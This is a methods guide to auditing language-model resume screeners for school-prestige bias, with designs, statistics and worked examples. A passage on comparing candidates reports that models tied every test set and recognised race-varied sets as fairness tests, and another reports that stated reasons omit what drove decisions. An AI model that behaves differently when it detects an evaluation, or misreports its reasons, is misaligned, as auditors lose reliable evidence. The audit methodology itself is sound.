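Leaving a master's unfinished is a signal in itself, which complicates using an unfinished degree to hold time constant. Stans, Ehrmantraut and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Higher Education on Employer Perceptions*, showed resumes to 433 German human resources managers. The applicants had a bachelor's degree alone, a quarter or three-quarters of a master's on top of it, or a completed master's. The managers preferred the completed master's to the bachelor's, but they rated applicants with an unfinished master's below those who had never started one, even if they had passed all their courses. They also saw the dropouts as weaker in traits such as perseverance. If a model reacts the same way, comparing finished with unfinished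 degrees will overstate what the degree adds.

Adding a master's degree to a resume usually also adds a second school and sometimes a new field. Verhaest and colleagues therefore gave their applicants the same bachelor's degree from the same college, and chose a master's in a matching field at the university publicly associated with that college. For Dana, the simplest equivalent is two economics degrees from the same university.

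### Varying everything independently or keeping resumes realistic

Auditors who vary several attributes at once often pair every school with every kind of experience. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used every combination of its attributes, deliberately breaking the correlations found among real freelancers. Because the attributes are then uncorrelated, the auditor can attribute a change in score to one of them and see whether its effect depends on the others.

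The drawback is that the test resumes no longer resemble those of real applicants. Naoki Egami and co-authors point out that the average effect of one attribute depends on how often the other attributes occur in the test. Most experiments give every combination equal weight, which can be far from how often each combination occurs among real applicants.

The effect of a school can depend on the rest of the resume. In their third experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache combined MIT or Guayaquil with a publication in either *Nature* or a small open-access journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. MIT candidates scored 0.15 points higher than Guayaquil candidates when both had published in *Nature*, and 0.53 points higher when both had published in the small journal. The overall school effect of 0.34 weights these two groups equally, but very few applicants have a *Nature* paper. If 2% did, the average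 would be 0.52. The school may have mattered less for candidates with a *Nature* paper partly because they already scored close to 8, which left less room for it to raise their scores. Either way, an auditor who uses only outstanding base resumes could wrongly conclude that the school hardly matters.

The alternative is to build resumes that keep the real correlations, as *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does with US population data. Comparing such resumes can show how large the gaps between groups would be among plausible applicants, but showing that the school caused a gap requires further causal assumptions.

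To estimate the causal effect of a school for realistic applicants, an auditor can sample base resumes that match the applicant pool and then swap the school on each one. Some swaps will produce improbable people, such as a Columbia graduate who has spent an entire career in one small Michigan town. The auditor can drop these, but then the schools are not all tested on the same resumes.

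## Getting a hiring recommendation from the model

The size of an education effect depends partly on what the auditor asks the model to do with the resume. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 language models pairs of resumes, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then swapped the names. When the models had to choose one candidate, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same resumes separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible (0.09 standard deviations), and no single model showed a statistically significant gap. An audit of school bias could likewise find a large effect with one response format and almost none with another.

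These are the main formats, with sample requests for Dana Mills's application. The model receives the job description along with each request.

| Response format | Sample request |
|---|---|
| Numerical score | "Score this applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Give only the number." |
| Yes or no | "Should we interview this applicant? Answer yes or no." |
| Rubric | "For each listed requirement, mark the evidence in this resume as present, absent or unclear." |
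| Choice between two | "Which of these two applicants should we interview, A or B?" |
| Ranking | "Put these four applicants in order, strongest first." |
| Salary estimate | "What yearly salary should we offer this applicant?" |
| Similarity search | No request. Software measures how closely the resume's text matches the job description. |

### Judging one resume at a time

Scores can register a small effect if the scale is fine enough, but many pairs tie on a coarse scale. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), three chatbots rated candidates in 200 pairs from 1 to 5. The two candidates in each pair had the same traits, listed in a different order. Between 39.5% and 77.5% of the pairs tied, depending on the model. A tie doesn't prove that the model assessed both candidates equally, because underlying assessments of 3.6 and 4.2 would both round to 4.

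A yes-or-no answer hides even more of the school's effect. If a model would interview Dana whichever school she attended, its answer stays the same even if changing the school brings her close to rejection. Auditors who use this format therefore need base resumes that get a mix of yes and no answers. The format is still worth using because it is closest to the decision that affects the applicant.

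Roy and colleagues tested how well different formats for the model's recommendation reflect a known change in qualifications. For each of 14 roles in India, in fields ranging from software to medicine, they had a model write a baseline resume with only the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each baseline, for a total of 210 resumes. Seven variants left out one to three required qualifications, and seven added one to three preferred ones. Fifteen specialists compared some of the variants with their baselines, and about 80% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order.

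Four open-weight models judged the resumes in six formats: a yes or no answer, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a rubric, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. Each model judged each resume 20 times. The table shows the number of roles, out of 14, in which the average judgment fell when one required qualification was removed from the resume.

| Model | Yes or no | Rating, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
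|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

Removing three required qualifications from the resume lowered every model's score in at least 13 roles, but it changed Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers in only two roles and MiniMax-M3's in five. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

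The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the 0–100 score. Any drop in the average score counts, however small, so random variation alone would produce a drop in about half of the roles. Yes-or-no answers often stay exactly the same, so chance produces fewer changes. The advantage is still too large to be due to chance alone. Roy and colleagues did not test school names, but swapping one school for another is probably a smaller change than removing a required skill. An audit that relies on yes-or-no answers could therefore easily miss the effect of a school swap.

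The cut-off score that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no answers varied between models. Roy and colleagues found it was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 would therefore mean an interview from either of the first two models and a rejection from the others. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cut-off matched the yes-or-no answers only about 80% of the time, with acceptances and rejections weighted equally, so an auditor can't assume that a gap in a model's scores will carry over to its decisions.

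A rubric shows which parts of the model's assessment are affected by a candidate's education. Changing Dana's school shouldn't affect whether her resume shows evidence of SQL, so if that mark changes, the school is influencing how the model assesses the rest of the resume. But a rubric with no line for the school can miss its effect on the overall judgment. The marks may also be wrong. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but detection of missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

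### Comparing candidates

A forced choice can expose a preference too small to change a score, because the model has to pick someone even when the candidates seem equal. Rozado's 56.9% would result if the model chose based on the name in about one pair in seven and split the rest evenly. Such a preference matters if an employer's tool compares applicants directly, but it may rarely change the outcome if the tool scores them separately.

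Comparing resumes doesn't always produce larger gaps than scoring them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies and activities associated with different ethnic groups and genders to resumes from Singapore. They tested 18 models using one-on-one comparisons and scores from 1 to 100. The average gap between the most and least favoured groups was 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the scoring test. The first figure measures how often a group won and the second how often it received the top score for a job, so they don't show that the formats are equally sensitive. Tan and colleagues also let the models declare a tie, which Rozado did not.

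Allowing ties can make a comparison useless for an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank sets of four applications that were identical except for one detail, with equal ranks allowed. The models tied every set, whether the detail was a hobby or a name that signalled race. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, they described 89% of the sets that varied race as fairness or bias tests, but they never described an application shown alone that way.

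The models may have declared the applications tied because they recognised a test, or because the texts were nearly identical. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate these explanations. Rewording may matter. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates when one resume was a reworded copy of the other. But that study tested older models, which could also explain the difference.

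An education audit is safer if each set includes only one version of Dana's resume, alongside applicants of varying quality. Over many sets, each school should appear equally often at each level of applicant quality and in each position. Vohra and Ravikiran used this design for names, and the models then described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests.

### Salary estimates and text similarity

A salary estimate has no pass/fail threshold, so it can show small differences in how a model treats two resumes. Keita and colleagues found that models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions of their resumes, while the lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men. Salary estimates are harder to interpret when the resumes differ by school, because graduates of famous universities often earn more. A model that estimates a higher salary for the Columbia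 version may just be predicting what the market pays. Asking the model what the employer should offer doesn't fully remove this ambiguity, since a sensible offer depends on what other employers would pay.

Similarity search turns the resume and the job description into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes systems that compare the two lists by cosine similarity. If r is the resume's list and j the job description's, the formula is

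similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom adjusts for how large the numbers in each list are. Exact ties are rare, so even a tiny effect can reorder applicants. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* reports that rankings from such systems are highly sensitive to changes that signal race or gender. A higher similarity score doesn't mean an applicant is more qualified. "Eastern Michigan University" might match a job in Michigan better than "Columbia University" does just because the school's name and the job description both mention the state.

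### Instructions about education

An effect of education on a model's hiring recommendation means something different if the employer asked for it. For example, the ranking prompt in *ConFit v3* (2026) requires the model to treat a degree level and relevant major as mandatory if the job description states them as requirements, and to lower the match for each mandatory criterion the applicant fails.

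The job description matters as much as the prompt, but auditors often leave it fixed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) lists its assumption of a neutral job description as a limitation. To test the wording of Dana's job description, an auditor could use four education entries: an economics degree from Columbia, the same degree from Eastern Michigan, no degree but two years of work in claims, and no degree but six years of work in claims. The last applicant is about Dana's age but worked during the four years Dana spent at university.

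| Wording of the job description | What it implies for the applicants without a degree |
|---|---|
| Education not mentioned | The employer has given no reason to mark them down for it |
| "Bachelor's degree preferred" | Some disadvantage follows from the wording, but its size is open |
| "Bachelor's degree required" | Both should fail |
| "Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience required" | The one with six years has a good case for passing |

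Auditors need the version with six years to test "or equivalent experience". If they only delete the degree, the applicant may not have equivalent experience, and a rejection would not show whether the model applied the clause. None of the four wordings gives a reason to prefer Columbia to Eastern Michigan, because both applicants hold the same degree.

The auditor can combine each of these four wordings with three prompts: one that doesn't mention education, one that tells the model to weigh educational background, and one that tells it to consider only skills and experience. This makes 12 conditions. With four education entries, each base resume needs 48 requests, so running each request five times for 100 base resumes would take 24,000 requests. The last prompt contradicts a job description that requires a degree, so the auditor should report that combination separately, as a test of which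 instruction the model follows.

The auditor then compares the education effect across the conditions. Suppose Columbia's advantage is 1 point when the prompt doesn't mention education and 6 points when it tells the model to weigh educational background. The instruction would account for 5 of the 6 points, and the employer could remove most of the effect by deleting it. If the advantage were 6 points under both prompts, deleting the instruction would not help. Telling the model to ignore the school might not help either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese resumes, found that explicit fairness instructions did not override what models inferred from names.

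Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning probably matters less. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of their prompts. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, a new wording changed ratings for Black-named applicants relative to White-named ones by 0.01 points. The change had first appeared to be a 0.32-point drop because the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker applications. An auditor can avoid this mistake by testing every education entry on every base resume under every wording.

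### Order effects

When a model sees several candidates, their order can influence its choice. Rozado found that models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly favoured that position. Roy and colleagues found the reverse, with all four of their models picking the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four resumes, the strongest did best when it was listed last.

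The direction of the order effect may depend on the quality of the candidates. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that three small models favoured the first of two strong resumes but the second of two weak ones. The length of the list may matter too. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that, on tasks other than hiring, most models increasingly favoured early positions as lists grew, up to 160 options. An auditor therefore has to measure the order effect for the model and task being tested and can't rely on a standard adjustment.

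Auditors usually correct for order effects by running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model picks the Columbia candidate in 80% of runs when that candidate is listed first and 40% when listed second. The average is 60%, a moderate preference for Columbia. An auditor who always listed Columbia first would have reported 80%. Four candidates can be listed in 24 orders, but four well-chosen orders put each candidate in each position once. Auditors need to swap labels and average the results too, because the models Rozado tested slightly preferred "Candidate A" to "Candidate B" when those labels replaced the names.

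Averaging over both orders can still miss a small preference if the model always gives its most likely answer. Yin and colleagues give an example that also works for schools. If a model scores the Columbia version at 5.1 and the Eastern Michigan version at 5.0, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, it will always pick the first candidate. Each school wins half the time, so the average shows no preference. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first candidate's score, Columbia wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall.

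*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects differently, as a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. It also found that these effects are rarer in larger models. Both interpretations can be right if the models are nearly but not quite indifferent. Repeated runs with some randomness can show whether a preference remains.

### Repeated runs and model settings

Most models have a temperature setting that controls this randomness. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and higher settings make other answers more common. Answers can still vary at zero, so Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per resume even then. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, have no temperature setting that users can change.

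To find out how an employer's tool treats applicants, an auditor should use the tool's own settings. A higher temperature is a useful extra test for hidden preferences. Either way, each request needs its own session. Repeating a request shows how stable the model's answers are, but the analysis has to treat 20 answers about one resume as evidence about only that resume.

Many models can also reason at length before they answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage of Black-named applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 rating points. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that reasoning caused the drop, but the possibility is a good reason to record whether reasoning was on. They could not turn it off for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

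The auditor should also record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the date and the full prompt. A product name such as "Gemini" is not enough, because it covers many versions. The record should contain every raw answer, including refusals. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* had to leave GPT-4o out of part of its analysis because the model refused 42% of the time. If a model refuses more often for one school than another, dropping the refusals could hide an education effect.

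### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

If an auditor asks the model why it rejected Dana, its answer may not mention what changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that changed models' yes-or-no decisions but rarely appeared in their written reasoning. In the hiring test, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when resumes showed Spanish ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. In a loan test, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in only 12.4% of its responses.

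A factor that appears in a model's reasoning may not have affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often wrote that applicants' demographics were irrelevant. Asking for reasons may also change the decision. Tan and colleagues found slightly larger average gaps between groups when models had to give reasons before deciding, but the effect varied by model and was not statistically reliable. If an employer's tool normally writes explanations, it should also write them during the audit, because leaving them out could change the scores.

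Comparing the matched resumes provides better evidence. Suppose a model accepts the Columbia version of Dana's resume for its "solid claims experience" and rejects the Eastern Michigan version for "limited experience". Both versions list the same two years in claims, so her experience cannot explain the difference.

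## From paired recommendations to a measured effect

Once the model has judged every version of every resume, the auditor has thousands of scores to reduce to a few numbers. Suppose group A contains Columbia and other very selective schools, and group B contains Eastern Michigan and other less selective ones. For one base resume r and one job j, the paired difference is

d(r, j) = A(r, j) − B(r, j).

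Here A(r, j) is the resume's average score for that job over all the group A schools and all repeated runs, and B(r, j) is the same average for group B. If the audit has n(o) pairs of a resume and a job in occupation o, the education effect in that occupation is

D(o) = [sum of d(r, j) over those pairs] / n(o).

These invented scores are for four applicants for junior analyst jobs.

| Base resume | Group A average | Group B average | Difference |
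|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Mills | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Second applicant | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Third applicant | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 |
| Fourth applicant | 6.4 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The education effect is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number, or 0.29 / √4 = 0.15. An auditor who compared the two columns as separate samples would get a standard error of 1.0, because the applicants differ from one another much more than the two versions of each applicant do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

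A regression can estimate the effects for all occupations at once:

score = a(r, j) + β × E + γ(o) × E + error.

E is 1 if the resume lists a group A school and 0 if it lists a group B school. The term a(r, j) gives each resume-job pair its own baseline, which removes differences in the applicants' strength. β is the education effect in a reference occupation, which has no γ term, and γ(o) is the effect in occupation o minus β. If every pair has the same number of scores from each group, β + γ(o) equals D(o), so the regression adds nothing to the simple averages. It becomes useful when some answers are missing or when the auditor also varies experience or skills. Without the γ terms, the regression gives one average effect, weighted toward occupations with more test resumes.

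The meaning of an education coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score software freelancers from 0 to 10. A bachelor's degree lowered the score by an average of 0.06 points compared with a master's. When they let the degree's effect vary with the freelancer's other attributes, the degree coefficient was nearly 0.10, because it then described only candidates who fitted the project perfectly in every other way.

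### Flips in each direction

For yes-or-no answers, let b be the number of matched pairs in which the model accepts the group A version and rejects the group B version. Let c be the number with the opposite result, and n the number of all pairs. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net effect = (b − c) / n.

The net effect is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Across 24,024 pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit of names, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The flip rate was therefore 5.8%, and the net effect was 2.1 percentage points.

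Auditors should report b and c separately because randomness produces flips in both directions. Suppose the model accepts version A with probability p and version B with probability q, independently. It flips in favour of A with probability p(1 − q) and in favour of B with probability q(1 − p), a difference of p − q. If p and q are both 0.5, noise alone flips half of all pairs, but flips are equally likely in each direction, so the net effect is zero on average.

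McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, checks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would explain. The statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the name made no difference and the pairs were independent, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it is 186.

The number of flips in each direction can be equal even when the school affects the tool's recommendations. A selective school might help applicants for analyst jobs and hurt applicants for warehouse jobs, and the two effects could cancel in the total. The auditor should therefore also count b and c within each occupation.

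Some audit designs force the number of flips in each direction to be equal. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs, changed signals such as age or disability in the same way for all of them, and ranked them again. In the versions with the most flips, about 16% of the top-ten candidates dropped out and 1.8% of the others moved in. Both figures amount to eight people, because another candidate replaced each one who left the top ten. McNemar's test, which they used, compares these two counts, so it could never have detected an effect. An auditor can avoid this by changing one candidate's school at a time and leaving the competing resumes alone.

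Recommendations that flip mostly in one direction when the school changes don't prove that the school matters either. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 passages and had four models judge whether each passage supported a stereotype-related conclusion about one of two people. The noise turned neutral judgments into biased ones up to 120 times as often as the reverse, though the imbalance was smaller for more robust models. Resume screening is a different task, but an irrelevant edit could also push its recommendations in one direction.

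### The noise baseline

The noise baseline is how often or how much the judgment changes when the resume is unchanged or edited in a way that should not matter. The simplest way to measure it is to repeat identical requests. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each freelancer and project three times at temperature zero, and the score varied in only 2.48% of cases, never by more than a point.

Repeated runs can also show which resumes get inconsistent results. *Bias in the Tails* measured the tone of the evaluative sentence in resume summaries. Among the cases in which changing the applicant's name shifted the tone unusually far, 72% to 88% also shifted that far when the model ran again with the same name. If the two kinds of shift were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Most of the large shifts after a name change therefore came from resumes on which the model was unstable anyway.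 This instability can still keep an applicant from getting a job, but it isn't evidence that the model favors one group.

A model can give the same answer to identical text every time and still change it when the wording changes slightly. To measure this, the auditor needs harmless edits. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, studied such edits in September 2026. They created six candidates for each of 17 occupations, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified, and presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways:

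- the original bullet points
- a longer version with redundant summary language
- paragraphs in place of bullets
- prose polished in the style of an AI writing tool
- text with the kind of errors that arise when software extracts it from a file

A program rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill, and 505 of the 510 resumes passed. The models scored each resume separately. For every two candidates i and j in the same occupation, the decision was then

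D(i, j) = sign(s(i) − s(j)),

where s(i) and s(j) are their scores. D is 1 if i scores higher, −1 if j does and 0 if they tie. A flip occurred when this decision differed between the original resumes and the rewritten ones.

Across 1,000 such comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B flipped 29.6% of the time and Mistral-7B 41.4%. Llama also scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, the best rate of the models, so a model can be fairly good at recognising qualifications and still be easily swayed by presentation. For Qwen2.5-7B, extraction errors caused the most flips (47.2%) and added verbiage the fewest (25.2%).

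These rates are alarming, but an auditor can't simply subtract 30% from the flip rate for a school swap. The models all had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small. A change from a tie to a preference counted as a flip, and a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, whose order changes easily. The edits also rewrote whole resumes, whereas a school swap changes a few words. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a baseline of about 5% using single-word synonyms and punctuation changes.

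A baseline is useful only if its edits resemble the change being tested. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, found that swapping one name for another in a professional profile moved a search system's score by 11.4% on average. Changing a number moved it by only 1.5%, but replacing the name with an invented string moved it by 13.7%. An auditor who compared the name swap only with the number change would have concluded that the system was unusually sensitive to names.

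For schools, the best baseline is probably a swap within the same group, such as Columbia for the University of Pennsylvania or Eastern Michigan for Central Michigan. This changes the same line of the resume by about the same amount but keeps prestige roughly constant. If, hypothetically, 9% of decisions flip when the swap crosses groups and 7% flip when it stays within one, the difference between the groups accounts for only about two percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran included a similar check for names, dividing applicants of the same race and sex into made-up groups to see how often their method found a false gap.

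### Why more model calls do not make the result more certain

Repeated runs produce more scores but add no new resumes or schools. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse repeated responses as if they came from independent participants.

Suppose an audit covers O occupations, N base resumes in total, S schools in each group and K runs of each version. Every resume appears with every school and applies for one job. The variance of the average education effect, which is the square of its standard error, is then roughly

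V(occupation)/O + V(resume)/N + 2V(school)/S + 2V(run)/(2NSK/2).

The last denominator, NSK, is the number of scores in each group. V(occupation) is the variance of the effect among occupations, and V(resume) is its variance among resumes in the same occupation. V(school) is the variance of effects specific to individual schools, and V(run) is the variance of repeated scores for identical text. Only the last term shrinks when K rises.

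The table uses 40 occupations, 400 base resumes and invented standard deviations of 0.2 for occupations, 0.4 for resumes, 0.2 for schools and 0.5 for runs. The naive column treats every score as independent, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

| Schools per group | Runs | Model calls | Naive standard error | Realistic standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3,200 | 0.046 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 10 | 32,000 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
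| 20 | 1 | 16,000 | 0.021 | 0.07 |

Doing ten times as many runs doesn't change the realistic standard error, but testing more schools halves it with half as many calls to the model. In ordinary tests of language models, Miller found that accounting for related questions could make the standard error three times as large.

Auditors often handle this with a cluster bootstrap. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 job postings at random from their sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. This range accounts for chance in the choice of postings but not in the choice of names. A school audit should resample schools as well as resumes and jobs, and it needs a reasonable number of each. Hoffmann and colleagues collected scores for 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project but had only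 16 project descriptions to cluster on. Chen and Xiao describe their intervals, based on 17 occupations, as exploratory.

Which sources of variation to include depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If an auditor tests all eight Ivy League universities and makes a claim only about them, the quirks of each school are part of the effect being measured. Those quirks become a source of error when the auditor uses eight schools to represent selective schools in general.

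### Testing forty occupations

An auditor who tests each occupation separately will probably find some effects by chance. If the auditor runs 40 independent tests at a 5% significance level and there is no true effect in any occupation, the expected number of false positives is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Results for different occupations are usually not independent in real audits, because the same schools appear in all of them. If Columbia's name raises scores for some reason unrelated to prestige, it may do so in many occupations at once. The average number of false alarms is still two if each test is valid on its own, but they come in clusters, so significant results in a dozen occupations could all be due to one school's name.

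The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each occupation's result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it misses many real effects. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were significant when tested individually but not after this correction for 14 models.

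The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position k at which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

The auditor reports the first k results as findings. Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first three limits are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so the first three results pass. The fourth and fifth exceed their limits of 0.005 and 0.00625. Without a correction, the auditor would report five occupations, and with the Bonferroni correction, only one.

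Both methods decide which estimates to report but leave the estimates themselves alone. This is a problem because the largest of 40 noisy estimates is probably too large. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) argues for partial pooling instead, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average:

pooled effect = w × D(o) + (1 − w) × M, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

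M is the average effect across occupations, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects among occupations, and s is the standard error of D(o). The noisier an occupation's estimate is, the more it moves toward the average.

Suppose the estimated effect for analysts is 0.40 points, with a standard error (s) of 0.15, and the average across occupations (M) and τ are both 0.10. Then w is 0.31 and the pooled effect is 0.19. If we treat M and τ as known, the uncertainty of the pooled effect is 1 / √(1/τ² + 1/s²) = 0.08. The effect for analysts is probably above zero, but there is little evidence that it is larger than in other occupations.

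Pooling seems the better default for an audit of many occupations, since the auditor usually wants to know the size of each effect as well as whether it exists. It assumes that the occupations are similar enough for data from some to improve the estimates for others, and it can hide a real outlier with few resumes. Outliers are a serious possibility, since *Audits as Evidence* (2019) found strong evidence in several field experiments that discrimination varied between jobs. *Reasonable uncertainty* (2025) explains that with only a few applications to each job, even an unlimited number of jobs may not show exactly how discrimination varies. Auditors of language models can largely avoid this limit by testing hundreds of resumes in each occupation.

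### No detectable effect and a negligible effect

A statistically nonsignificant result may only mean the audit was too small. With four schools per group and a standard error of 0.15, an auditor would miss a true effect of 0.3 points almost half the time. If the estimate were 0.05, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.24 to 0.34, so an effect of 0.3 would still be quite possible.

To show that an effect is negligible, the auditor has to choose a margin before seeing the results and then show that the effect is smaller than the margin. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

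Vohra and Ravikiran did this for names. They took their margin for rankings, 0.067 positions, from the largest gap in an earlier study. Their first estimate for Black applicants in hiring was 0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20, so both no gap and a gap of the published size were still possible. After adding 12,000 ranking slots, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and medical triage, the smallest gaps they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could not rule out a gap of 0.067.

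They also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings to check that their method would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. An education audit can do the same by adding a fixed amount to the scores of one group of schools and checking whether the analysis recovers it.

Conversely, an effect can be statistically significant and still fall below the margin. In tests by Yashwant and colleagues, one version of the resumes raised the average similarity score by 0.0074, which was significant even after correction but well within the 0.02 margin they had declared beforehand. The choice of margin therefore matters, and a sensible one depends on how the gap would change a shortlist.

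### From a score gap to a shortlist

This illustration converts a gap in scores into a difference in shortlisting rates. It assumes that both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.3, the figure Hoffmann and colleagues found for their freelancers. The cut-off admits 10% of the favoured group. The illustration uses two gaps from their study. The first, 0.06 points, is the average difference between a bachelor's and a master's degree. The second, 0.3 points, is the penalty for knowing a closely related programming tool instead of the required one.

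1. In a normal distribution, the top 10% starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The cut-off is therefore 1.28 × 1.3 = 1.67 points above the favoured group's average.
2. If the other group's average is 0.3 points lower, the cut-off is 1.97 points above it, or 1.97 / 1.3 = 1.51 standard deviations.
3. About 6.5% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so 6.5% of the other group reach the shortlist.

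With a gap of 0.06 points, the cut-off is 1.73 points or 1.33 standard deviations above the other group's average, and 9.2% get through. The general formula is

other group's rate = 1 − Φ(z + g/σ),

where z is the cut-off's distance above the favoured group's average in standard deviations, g is the gap, σ is the standard deviation and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

| Favoured group's rate | Other group's rate, gap of 0.3 | Other group's rate, gap of 0.06 |
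|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.9% | 48.2% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 0.88% |

The same gap matters more in relative terms when the cut-off is more selective. With a gap of 0.3 points, the other group's rate is 82% of the favoured group's when half of the favoured group gets through, 65% at the 10% cut-off and 53% at the 1% cut-off. Only the first figure would satisfy the four-fifths rule of thumb.

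The flip rate moves the opposite way. If the gap is the same for every applicant, the flip rate for matched pairs is the difference between the two shortlisting rates, which is 9.1% at the 50% cut-off and 3.5% at the 10% cut-off. An auditor who reported only the flip rate could conclude that a stricter cut-off had made the school matter less, when it had made the other group's relative disadvantage worse.

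The effect of a gap depends as much on the spread of scores as on the size of the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak profiles, and applicants for a real job may be more alike. If that halved the standard deviation, a gap of 0.3 points would lower the other group's rate at the 10% cut-off to 4.1% instead of 6.5%. Real scores are also often whole or half points, so many applicants can tie at the cut-off. A small gap may change nothing, or it may move a large group of applicants across the cut-off at once. The auditor should therefore apply the employer's own cut-off to the actual scores wherever possible.

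## What audits of school names have found, by model and occupation

Only a few audits have changed the school on a resume and asked a language model for a hiring judgment. Most audits keep education the same and vary the applicant's name or other signs of identity, as Keita and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did in 2026. The evidence on schools comes mainly from two studies. Iso and colleagues swapped school names on real resumes and had 12 models score them. Basu and Chakraborty swapped marks of prestige in short written scenarios and asked 11 newer models for a decision. Both studies report that these swaps affect models' judgments more than changing the applicant's name does. That is probably true, but neither study shows how much a famous school helps an applicant.

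### In how many occupations the school mattered
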